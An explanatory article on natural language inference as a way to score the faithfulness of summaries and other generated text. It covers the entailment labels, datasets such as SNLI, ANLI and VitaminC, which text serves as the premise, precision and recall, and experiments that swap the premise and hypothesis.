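# Natural language inference as a measure of content preservation and factuality in generated text

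## What is natural language inference, and how does it produce a score for generated text?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text assumed to be true (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second text (the hypothesis). Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment, after a series of contests that began in 2005. For about the first decade, they used NLI mainly to test how well computer systems handled the meaning of sentences. Once language models became fluent, their summaries, paraphrases and answers were more likely to fail on content than on grammar, and evaluators wanted to check that content against a source without paying someone to read both. They can do this by giving an NLI model the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, then using the probability of entailment as a score.

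### Three labels and a loose notion of entailment

The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) provides simple examples of the labels. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave crowdworkers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions, one for each label. If the original caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it is definitely true of the same photo. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, but the dogs may not be young and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

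Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether we assume they describe the same thing. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions partly because two captions of one photo must describe the same scene. Scoring a summary against its article relies on a similar assumption, which is usually reasonable.

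The instructions told workers to use what they knew about the world, as well as the caption, to decide what was "definitely true", so the label doesn't mean strict logical entailment. The standard definition is looser still. In NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". In formal semantics, one text entails another only if the second is true in every circumstance in which the first is. Logicians who want to study that stricter relation have to do so separately, as *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does.

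Pairs labelled by 100 people show how far readers stretch the looser relation. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined several hundred such pairs. For nearly all of them, only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on a label. In one premise, somebody calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it absurd, and 63 of the 100 annotators chose entailment while 35 chose neutral. In another pair, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of the 100 chose entailment, even though a checker of generated text should catch an invented attribution. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that such habits could cause trouble for people who use NLI labels to evaluate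 generated text.

Papers disagree about whether this looseness is a defect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that it leaves no norm for deciding whether an inference is correct, and that this may harm models trained on such labels. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) defends it, arguing that NLI was meant to capture what a reasonable, informed person would plausibly infer, that people legitimately differ about this, and that a single "true" label per pair hides the difference. Both positions imply that an entailment score predicts a typical reader's judgment and does not prove that the inference is correct.

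### What the models learn from

Five datasets are often used to train the NLI models that evaluators use. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe MultiNLI, which followed SNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They kept SNLI's procedure but drew premises from ten genres, including phone calls, fiction, government reports and travel guides.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) dataset by giving writers a passage and a target label and having them rewrite the hypothesis until a model got it wrong or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the examples the model got wrong. Over three rounds, the models became stronger and the examples harder. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa, a widely used language model, scored about 91% on MultiNLI but only 25% and 22% on ANLI's second and third rounds,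 where guessing gives 33%. These low scores were partly due to the writers having targeted closely related models. Still, the results clearly show that a model with high accuracy on ordinary pairs can fail on more difficult ones.

The other two datasets come from fact-checking, where the labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, altered many of them, and looked for evidence in the encyclopedia. About 17% of the claims require combining evidence from several sentences. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used Wikipedia's edit history to build VitaminC, which pairs claims with a sentence before and after a factual edit, so that one changed detail changes the label. If an edit raises a car's reported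 sales from 4.7 to 5.264 million, the claim that sales exceeded 5 million goes from refuted to supported. A classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its prediction in only 56% of such cases; adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%.

| Dataset | Size | Premises | Premise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 570,152 pairs | Photo captions | 14 words on average |
| MultiNLI | About 433,000 pairs | Sentences from ten genres | 22 words on average, 401 at most |
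| ANLI | 162,865 training pairs | Short passages from Wikipedia, news, fiction and other sources | 250 to 600 characters in round one |
| FEVER | 185,445 claims | Wikipedia sentences | 59 words on average |
| VitaminC | More than 400,000 pairs | Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit | 28 words on average |

The lengths for FEVER and VitaminC come from *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets. The news articles in the same comparison average roughly 320 to 550 words, and the mismatch in length with the training premises causes further errors.

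### From two texts to a number

Most NLI models in this line of work are cross-encoders, which process the premise and the hypothesis together as one sequence with a marker between them. The representation of each word draws on all the others, so a date in the premise and a date in the hypothesis can affect each other's representations. The alternative is to compress each text into its own vector and then compare the two vectors, but the compression may lose details such as the date.

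Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, in *NLI to the Rescue*, write the computation for a document d and a summary s as

P(y | d, s) = softmax(f(E(d, s)))

Here E is the encoder that processes the two texts, and f is a small classification layer that turns the encoder's output into three raw numbers, one for each label y. The softmax function raises Euler's number (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum. If the raw numbers are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction, the powers are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 9.406, gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. From here on, e, n and c stand for the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, which always sum to 1.

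The simplest entailment score is e itself, here 0.786. *TRUE* used this score, with an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ANLI. Other evaluators use a combination such as e − c. A threshold turns the score into a verdict, so this summary passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.8. The model doesn't determine the right threshold. *TRUE* tuned its thresholds on labelled examples to balance catching bad texts against wrongly rejecting good ones. The score of 0.786 is the probability the model assigns to the entailment label for the whole hypothesis, not the share of the summary that the source supports.

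All this takes the source as premise, which tests whether the output adds anything unsupported. Swapping the texts tests whether anything is missing.

### Why evaluators turned to entailment

Older measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, long the standard scores for summaries and translations, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, show how this can fail: "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Measures based on embeddings, such as BERTScore, compare vectors that represent words in context. They handle synonyms better, but two surnames or two years play much the same role in a sentence and tend to have similar vectors, so a wrong name or year lowers the score only slightly.

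The PAWS dataset consists of sentence pairs designed with this weakness in mind. In one pair, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays drums in the source, but their roles are swapped in the supposed paraphrase. *TRUE* measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.938 for true paraphrases and 0.934 for false ones, which is too close for any threshold to separate them well.

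Summarisation systems make similar errors. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) found that most errors in model outputs involved names, numbers and pronouns. It also cites studies in which up to 30% of summaries contained a factual inconsistency. Those systems are long out of date, but a wrong name in an otherwise faithful sentence is still the clearest case for measuring meaning instead of resemblance.

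### Why neutral counts as failure

"Neutral" is one of three possible correct answers in an NLI test, but it indicates a fault in a summary that should contain only what its source supports. Suppose a model gives an output probabilities of 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. A check for contradictions alone would pass this output, even though the model assigns little probability to the source supporting it. Evaluators therefore score by the entailment probability, e, rather than by the absence of contradiction, c. *TRUE* also groups neutral claims with refuted ones as inconsistent, but makes an exception for opinions and small talk. For example, a chatbot that says it has never heard of stamps has made no factual claim about the source, though an NLI model may well give the reply a low score.

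Generated content that the source does not support is usually called hallucination. It is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Badathala and colleagues map the NLI labels directly onto these two kinds, with contradiction corresponding to intrinsic hallucination and neutrality to extrinsic. They produced intrinsic examples by swapping names, so that a basketball game between Great Britain and Greece became one between Turkey and Greece.

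In practice, contradiction and neutral are harder to tell apart. Huang and colleagues describe a summary that moves an earthquake from northern to central Italy, an intrinsic error. The summary also reports at least seven dead and more than 100 injured, which they class as extrinsic. But according to the article, there were no immediate reports of injuries, so another reader could fairly call the casualties a contradiction. Annotation rules also differ. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since she might hold two citizenships. Under SNLI's instructions, many people would probably have chosen contradiction. Bowman and colleagues also found that annotators agreed least on the neutral label. A low e is therefore safer to interpret than the split between n and c.

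### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose an article reports a tremor near Lucca without naming the region, and a summary says that the tremor struck Tuscany. The statement is true, because Lucca is in Tuscany, but the article doesn't support it, so it is an extrinsic hallucination under the strict rule that *TRUE* applies. If an article gets the magnitude wrong and the summary copies the mistake, the summary is faithful to the article but false.

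A text is faithful if the given source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. Many papers blur this distinction by calling faithfulness "factual consistency", and *TRUE* uses both "faithful" and "factual" to mean supported by the source. Kryściński and colleagues state that checking a text against its source does not guarantee that the source is right.

An entailment score is meant to measure faithfulness, but outside knowledge can distort it. SNLI's annotators used their general knowledge when they chose labels, so a model trained on those labels may accept Tuscany as entailed because a well-informed reader would. A strict evaluator would count that as an error.

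### Three ways to grade a score

Researchers evaluate a score by comparing it with human judgements. When people have rated the texts on a scale, the usual statistic is Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the score's ordering of the texts matches the raters' ordering. Suppose four summaries have human ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and entailment scores of 0.10, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.97. The orders match except that the middle two are swapped, and the correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the correlation.

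When people have given yes-or-no judgments instead, plain accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 summaries are supported, a checker that passes all 100 is 90% accurate but catches none of the unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so this checker scores 50%, the mean of 100% and 0%. A checker that passes 72 of the 90 supported summaries and rejects 7 of the 10 unsupported ones scores 75%, the mean of 80% and 70%, although its plain accuracy is only 79%. The correction matters because real datasets are unbalanced. In *TRUE*, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 10% in one collection to 82% in another.

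Balanced accuracy needs a threshold, and a badly chosen one can make a good score look poor. ROC AUC avoids this choice by measuring the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. For example, if supported texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and unsupported ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the supported text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100, as *TRUE* does when it reports 51.1 for word overlap on the PAWS pairs and 86.4 for its NLI model.

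With a high AUC, the user still has to choose a threshold. If every supported text scored between 0.03 and 0.05 and every unsupported one below 0.02, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject every text, including the supported ones.

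## Which text should be the premise?

An NLI model accepts two texts in either order, so accidentally swapping them changes the scores without causing an error message. With the source as the premise (the forward direction), the score estimates whether the source supports everything in the output. With the output as the premise (the backward direction), the score estimates whether the output keeps everything in the source. An evaluator who measures the wrong direction can end up preferring the worse text.

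### Entailment as containment

The difference is easiest to see if we treat a text as a set of facts. Let F(T) be the set of facts that a text T states. A premise P then entails a hypothesis H when every fact in H is also in P:

F(H) ⊆ F(P)

The forward direction uses the source S as the premise and tests whether S contains every fact in the output O, written F(O) ⊆ F(S). One fact in O that S lacks is enough to fail, so this test detects hallucination but not omission. The backward direction uses O as the premise and tests whether F(S) ⊆ F(O). It detects omission but not hallucination, because an output fails if it leaves out even one fact from S. If an output passes both tests, F(S) = F(O) and the two texts are equivalent.

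The tests correspond to precision and recall, a pair of measures familiar from research on search engines:

precision = |F(O) ∩ F(S)| / |F(O)|

recall = |F(O) ∩ F(S)| / |F(S)|

The bars give the size of a set, and ∩ gives the facts that both texts state. Precision is the share of the output's facts that the source supports, and it equals 1 exactly when F(O) ⊆ F(S). Recall is the share of the source's facts that the output keeps, and it equals 1 exactly when F(S) ⊆ F(O).

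An entailment label for two whole texts shows only whether one text supports every statement in the other. A summary with one invented fact among twenty fails just like one in which all twenty are invented. To measure the share of supported statements, an evaluator has to split the texts into statements and check each one.

### Four outputs about a clinic

For example, the source "The clinic opened in 2019 and treats 40 patients a week" states two facts. The table gives the labels a careful reader would choose for four possible outputs, and each output's precision and recall, calculated by counting facts.

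| Output | Forward | Backward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The clinic, which opened in 2019, sees 40 patients each week." | Entailment | Entailment | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| One-fact summary: "The clinic opened in 2019." | Entailment | Neutral | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Invented city: "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019 and treats 40 patients a week." | Neutral | Entailment | 2/3 | 2/2 |
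| Contradiction: "The clinic opened in 2012 and treats 40 patients a week." | Contradiction | Contradiction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The one-fact summary is faithful, but it fails the backward test because nobody could infer the number of patients from it. The copy with the invented city passes the backward test because it still contains everything in the source. A forward score therefore ranks the summary above the copy, while a backward score reverses that order, so a hallucination check run backward would reject the faithful summary and approve the copy with the invented city.

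The paraphrase and the contradiction get the same label in both directions, so pairs like them are poor tests of a scoring program. Code that swaps the premise and hypothesis can still give sensible results on them. PAWS has this limitation because, as *TRUE* notes, its false paraphrases usually contradict the original. A good result on PAWS is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are in the right order. The one-fact summary and the invented city do expose a swap, and running them through the code takes seconds.

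The forward direction is also flawed, because it rewards saying less. Deleting a fact from an output can never turn a pass into a failure, since any part of F(O) is still inside F(S). A summary that said only "There is a clinic" would pass, but it would be useless. Adding a fact, however, always carries some risk. Suppose each fact in a summary has an independent 95% chance of being right. A one-fact summary then passes with probability 0.95, but a ten-fact summary passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, even though the accuracy per fact is the same.

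Maynez, Narayan and colleagues make the same point about news in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). A system can get a high score just by returning the first sentence of the article, which the article always entails. They recommend pairing the entailment score with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares the summary with one written by a person. The backward direction on its own has the opposite fault, because an output that copies the whole article and then adds invented paragraphs gets a perfect score.

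### Where the set picture is too simple

The clinic source entails that the clinic treats more than 30 patients a week, but doesn't state it. If F(T) includes only the facts that T states, the containment test wrongly rejects this inference. Including everything T entails would avoid this error, but it would give every text infinitely many facts (the clinic opened in 2019 or 2020, in 2019 or 2021, and so on), so we couldn't count them to calculate precision or recall.

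Some facts also follow only from several source sentences together. If one sentence gives the year the clinic opened and another says that its founder retired that year, a reader can work out when the founder retired. A checker that compares the output with one source sentence at a time will miss this inference.

When a sentence contains a negation, a shorter version can claim more. "The clinic treats children on Sundays" entails "The clinic treats children", so cutting "on Sundays" is safe. But cutting it from "The clinic does not treat children on Sundays" produces a much stronger claim that the original doesn't support. Here the shorter sentence entails the longer one, because a clinic that treats no children at all also treats none on Sundays. The stricter definition from formal semantics handles both cases because it compares the situations in which each text is true, not the facts each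 text states.

Vague words are hard to judge under either definition. Whether a clinic with 40 patients a week is "small" depends on what the reader compares it with. Comparing texts as sets of facts also doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, since a wrong year and an invented city are both facts that the source lacks. This hardly matters for a pass-or-fail check of faithfulness, because neutral and contradiction both count as failures.

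The picture fits best when the source is a list of separate, positive and exact facts, which is roughly what a database record is.

### A two-way check for text generated from data

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, built a measure for systems that turn data records into sentences. An output is correct if it mentions all the input facts and only those facts, so the measure tests entailment between input and output in both directions.

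Each input fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Blue Spice, eat type, pub). NLI models are trained on sentences, so Dušek and Kasner first use a template to turn each triple into a sentence. Here, the template "[subject] is a [object]" gives "Blue Spice is a pub". They tried one template for each predicate, and also a single fallback template for all predicates, "The [predicate] of [subject] is [object]". Their model is RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, with no further training on the task.

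To look for omissions, they use the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Checking the facts separately, rather than as one joined hypothesis, identifies which fact is missing. To look for hallucinations, they join all the facts into one premise and use the generated text as the hypothesis, because a sentence may draw on several facts and no single fact would entail it. A check succeeds if entailment gets the highest of the three probabilities.

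In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The system wrote "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave these probabilities for entailment (e), neutral (n) and contradiction (c):

| Premise | Hypothesis | e | n | c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Pass |
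| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Hallucination |

Both verdicts are right, because the output never mentions a pub and the data never mention children. The labels behind them are more doubtful. The model was fairly confident of contradiction, but most readers would probably call both failed pairs neutral, since plenty of pubs admit children. The mistake doesn't change either verdict here because only entailment counts as a pass.

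The measure outputs one of four results (correct, omission, hallucination, or both faults) and a confidence score, which is the lowest entailment probability among all the checks. For Blue Spice, the score is 0.04. Because the score is a minimum, one failed check gives the whole text a low score, however well the system expressed the other facts.

Dušek and Kasner tested the measure on two collections of system outputs. One of them, E2E, contains 13,230 restaurant descriptions from 21 systems. They took the reference verdicts from a script that searches for hand-written patterns, because the available crowd ratings had proved unreliable. With a template for each predicate, the measure agreed with the script on 91.1% of texts when all four results were distinguished, and on 93.3% when texts were classed only as correct or incorrect. Using the single fallback template instead lowered these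 figures to 84.6% and 87.4%.

WebNLG covers a wider range of topics and has 2,230 outputs from ten systems. Crowdworkers had rated each output from 1 to 3, and Dušek and Kasner counted it as correct if its average rating was 2.5 or more. Accuracy was lower here, though still above 75%. The Spearman correlation between the confidence score and the ratings was about 0.63. On the same collection, BLEU had reached 0.59 and METEOR, another word-overlap measure, had reached 0.73, but both need human-written reference texts.

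Some of the disagreement came from errors in the reference verdicts. Dušek and Kasner reread 100 disputed texts from each collection and judged their own measure correct on 42 from WebNLG and 45 from E2E. The crowdworkers had marked down accurate sentences for clumsy grammar, and the script didn't recognise "for all the family" as meaning that a restaurant is family-friendly.

The measure's own errors often came from the wording of the templates. For the book Aenir, one template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the model rejected the correct output "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination. Other errors came from vague or conventional language. Systems wrote "cheap" for a price range of less than £20 and "adult only" for a restaurant that is not family-friendly. Both count as acceptable in the E2E data, but the measure rejected them because neither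 strictly follows from the record. A stricter reader might also reject "adult only", since a restaurant can be unsuitable for families without banning children.

Experts had also annotated two smaller E2E samples, which give a cleaner test. On 400 outputs from one system, the NLI measure was 97.8% accurate and the hand-written script 99.5%. The reported rates imply that only 38 of those texts were faulty, so balanced accuracy is a fairer figure. For the NLI measure, it is about 96%.

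The other sample had 200 descriptions by human writers, whose wording varies more. On these, the measure's accuracy fell to 70.0%, compared with 88.5% for the script, and its balanced accuracy works out to about 69%. The NLI check did well on that system's formulaic sentences but much worse on freer prose. Modern systems write more like these human writers, so the lower figure may be the better guide to current use.

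### When the output should leave things out

The two-way check requires the output to include every input fact, but a summary is meant to omit most of the article. The backward check will therefore fail on every good summary, and the only outputs that pass will be about as long as the source.

Dušek and Kasner suggest two approaches for tasks that involve choosing content. An evaluator can check for hallucination alone or, if there is an explicit record of which facts the system was supposed to include, check for both hallucination and omission against those facts.

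Most evaluators of summaries check only for hallucination. *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, compares each summary sentence with the entire source document and reports the share of sentences that the document entails. This score measures sentence-level precision and has no recall term. The paper also reports ROUGE against reference summaries, much as Maynez and colleagues advised.

In *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*, Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues (2024) give a system several reviews of a hotel or other business, with certain passages highlighted. The system must write a coherent text that covers all the highlights and adds as little else as possible. To measure faithfulness, they join the highlights into one premise, use each output sentence as a hypothesis and average the entailment scores.

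The premise here is the highlighted text, not the full reviews. A sentence can be true to the reviews and still fail because it reports something outside the highlights. A model without access to the highlights scored 53.7 out of 100 on this measure, while a model given only the highlights scored 84.6. The evaluator must therefore decide which content the output may use, as well as the direction of entailment.

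Slobodkin and colleagues rated 100 outputs themselves for faithfulness and for coverage of the highlights. They compared the ratings with each measure using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The forward entailment score correlated with faithfulness at 0.67 but with coverage at only 0.09, so it is almost useless for judging whether the output is complete.

For coverage they trained a separate model, which reached 0.50. They also tried an NLI model with the output as premise and the highlights as hypotheses. This gave comparable results but needed much more computing time and memory.

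Their definition of coverage is looser than backward entailment. If a highlight praises "great sushi", an output that mentions "great food" counts as covering it. Likewise, "the rooms are clean" can cover separate remarks about clean beds, spotless bathrooms and clean windows. But "great food" doesn't entail "great sushi", since the food might be pasta. A backward entailment check would therefore report an omission, which would be correct for a paraphrase but is too strict for a digest of eight reviews.

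### Precision and recall over single statements

Evaluators can also split both texts into short statements and count how many statements in each are supported by the other. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, did this for systems that recommend a product and explain why the user would like it. To build the reference, they used a language model to extract single-point statements, such as "the material feels cheap", from the user's actual review.

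Suppose that the generated explanation contains n statements and the reference contains m. For precision, each generated statement gets the highest entailment score that it reaches with any reference statement, and the measure averages these n scores. For recall, each reference statement gets its highest score with any generated statement, and the measure averages these m scores:

precision = (1/n) Σₖ maxₗ f(gₖ, rₗ)

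recall = (1/m) Σₗ maxₖ f(rₗ, gₖ)

Here gₖ is a generated statement, rₗ is a reference statement, and f is either the entailment probability e or the difference e − c. With e − c, a statement that contradicts the reference results in a lower average than an irrelevant one. With e and a perfect model, the clinic example gives the fractions in the table, where the one-fact summary has precision 1 and recall 1/2.

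Kabongo and Guigue tested six recommendation systems on five categories of Amazon reviews. Entailment precision ranged from 4.66% to 24.80%, and recall never exceeded 14.02%. The same systems had BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.90.

NRT, an older recurrent neural network, had the highest precision in the whole comparison, on phones and accessories, but its recall in that category was 3.67%. Kabongo and Guigue explain that a model can inflate its precision by producing a few statements that are common in the data. A reader who looked only at precision, which can reward a model for saying less, would have picked NRT as the best system for phones.

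Kabongo and Guigue also had a language model judge each statement against the other side's full text. On the phone data, this moved NRT from first to last in precision and XRec, a system built on a large language model, from last to first. They attribute the fact that the two measures generally disagree to the entailment measure comparing only one pair of statements at a time, so that a statement that needs support from two others gets no credit.

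The low figures overstate how much these systems invent. The reference a system has to predict is what one user chose to write about a product, so a sensible reason that the user didn't mention lowers precision just as a false one does.

### How papers word the direction

Kabongo and Guigue's formula doesn't specify which argument of f is the premise. For precision, the premise has to be the reference statement. If it were the generated statement, an explanation that praised a restaurant's sushi would get full credit against a review that praised only its food, even though the review doesn't support the extra detail. In their measure based on a language model, the statement being judged comes first and the evidence second. The entailment formula probably follows the same order, which would make the reference the premise for precision.

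Maynez and colleagues' choice of premise is harder to interpret. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and applied it to BBC articles paired with one-sentence summaries written by several systems and by the journalists. When they introduce the results, they write that "Ideally a summary should entail the document", or perhaps be neutral towards it. The caption of their results table also gives the share of summaries that entail the document. Read literally, this is the backward direction, and no real summary could entail its article, because one sentence cannot state everything the article does. Their reason for the wording is that a summary stands in for its document by highlighting the most important content.

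Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the opposite direction. The introduction refers to "the degree to which a summary is entailed by the source document", and when they use the score to choose among summaries, they again describe it as the probability that the document entails the summary. Their warning about copying the first sentence makes sense only if the document is the premise. *TRUE* cites the paper as the origin of using the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and Slobodkin and colleagues also cite it for this practice.

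Public sources don't establish the order in which the classifier received the two texts. Maynez and colleagues posted only one version of the paper, with the same number of pages as the conference publication, so no later revision corrects the wording. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, the accompanying data record the passages that human workers marked as hallucinated, which doesn't help determine the classifier's inputs.

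The results suggest that the document was probably the premise. The classifier chose entailment for 29.6% to 41.8% of summaries, depending on the system. Those rates are believable if it was testing whether articles entail their summaries, but would be very odd if it was testing whether single sentences entail whole articles. This remains an inference, since a classifier trained on short pairs might behave oddly on long ones. Anyone reproducing the scores could check by trying both orders.

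*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) uses both directions. It judges each summary sentence with passages from the document as the premise, but it first has to find the relevant document sentences. Suppose an article gives the clinic's opening year in one sentence and its weekly patients in another, and a summary sentence combines them. A forward search over single sentences may miss both, because neither entails the summary sentence. The summary sentence does entail each of them, so the method also runs the model backward to find such sentences. It then joins the sentences it has found and runs the final check forward.

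### Choosing the direction

The hypothesis should be the text that might contain information the other lacks. This is the output when checking for additions and the source when checking for omissions. A task that forbids both needs both checks. The evaluator should keep the two scores separate at least until the faults are clear, since a high score in one direction can obscure a complete failure in the other when the two are averaged.

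The hypothesis also has to be a statement. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of inexpensive hallucination detectors, found that an NLI model flagged correct answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two" as hallucinations, because a bare name or number contains too little for the model to check against the premise. Joining the question and answer into a full sentence should reduce this problem. It won't help with fluent but false answers, such as the wrong founding city for the department store Belk that the same model accepted.

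| Task | Direction | What to compare the output with |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | Forward; measure coverage separately | The whole document |
| Answer based on evidence | Forward, with the answer as a full sentence | The evidence |
| Paraphrase or other rewrite that should keep everything | Both | The original |
| Text from data that should mention every fact | Both, with one backward check per fact | All the input facts |
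| Text from content that somebody has selected | Both, with a looser backward check if generalising is allowed | The selected content only |
| Explanation with a reference to match | Both, statement by statement | The reference statements |

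## What happens to the scores when the two texts are swapped?

Swapping the two texts should change the correct label for some pairs but not others. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, used this to test NLI models. Crowdworkers who write hypotheses favour certain words for certain labels, such as "nobody" for a contradiction, and a model can learn to rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences. Swapping moves the words into the premise, so such a model should do worse.

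### Which labels should survive

Wang and colleagues argue from propositional logic that a contradiction holds in either order, because if the premise rules out the hypothesis, the hypothesis also rules out the premise. An entailment usually holds in only one order. They also treat neutral as symmetrical, reasoning that two sentences with no clear relation have none in either order. After a swap, a good model should therefore keep its accuracy on contradiction and neutral pairs, but its accuracy on entailment pairs should fall sharply if the original labels still count as correct.

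They tried this on six models, all older than RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that received the original label, before and after the swap.

| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6 → 8.0 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 |
| InferSent | 88.0 → 8.7 | 85.9 → 68.2 | 79.5 → 71.2 |
| DGA | 85.4 → 42.2 | 71.1 → 65.0 | 70.0 → 61.9 |
| ESIM | 88.4 → 32.4 | 86.1 → 70.1 | 80.1 → 72.0 |
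| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 |
| ADV | 85.4 → 86.0 | 75.1 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 50.7 |

The large falls on entailment are desirable, but the losses on contradiction are faults, because swapping the texts doesn't change the correct label. InferSent lost almost 18 points on contradiction, while KIM, which draws on a database of synonyms and antonyms, lost about 5. Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had overestimated several of these models, and that some seemed to rely on word patterns.

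ADV, whose training penalises predictions that break logical rules, labelled 86% of the swapped entailment pairs as entailments, about as many as before the swap. Wang and colleagues say only that this needs more investigation. It would be a serious fault in a model used to score summaries, because a model that gives the same answer whichever text comes first can't distinguish a summary that omits a fact from one that invents one.

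Newer models may have a milder form of this problem. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) examined entailments between predicates, such as the inference from "she bought the house" to "she owned the house", which does not hold in reverse. It found that language models had limited ability to learn the direction of these entailments, despite good results on standard NLI tests, and that existing datasets did not test for this ability. So a model's score may change less than it should when the texts are swapped.

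### Neutral pairs can turn into entailments

The neutral label is the weak point in the swap test. If the premise is "A man is outside" and the hypothesis is "A man is eating outside", the pair is neutral, since he might be doing something else. Swapping the sentences makes the pair an entailment. The same happens whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise and adds a detail, as with the clinic in Leeds.

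| Correct label before the swap | Correct label after the swap |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment if the texts are equivalent, otherwise neutral |
| Neutral | Entailment if the old hypothesis implies everything in the old premise, otherwise neutral |
| Contradiction | Contradiction |

Wang and colleagues give an example of a neutral label that changes, in which "I bought books" is followed by "I bought 5 books", but they assume that most neutral labels survive the swap. Their evidence is that accuracy fell by similar amounts on neutral and contradiction pairs, by an average of about 10 and 12 points on the test set. This reasoning is circular, because it uses the models' behaviour to decide which labels are correct, and the test was meant to check that behaviour. For KIM and ADV, accuracy also fell about twice as much on neutral pairs as on contradictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge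 that this may be because the two models correctly predicted the new labels of pairs whose labels had changed.

An appendix to the paper helps to separate the two explanations. For each of five models, Wang and colleagues collected the 400 pairs it most often got wrong after the swap. Between 20% and 23% were neutral pairs that the model labelled as entailments, and some of those answers were probably right. The largest group, 33% to 43%, were contradictions that the model labelled as neutral. Changed labels can't explain those errors, so the main conclusion of the swap test holds, although the figures for neutral pairs are hard to interpret.

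The assumption matters more in a second experiment, where Wang and colleagues swapped some of the neutral and contradiction pairs in the training data and kept their labels. A model trained this way may wrongly learn that "I bought 5 books" doesn't entail "I bought books". When they swapped all the eligible pairs, InferSent did slightly better on a test of antonyms, but ESIM's accuracy on a test with distracting word overlap fell from 57% to 38%. They didn't check how much of that loss came from wrong labels.

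Even contradiction, which is symmetrical in logic, can depend on the order of the texts in practice. In SICK, another NLI dataset, human annotators labelled some pairs as contradictions in one order but neutral in the other.

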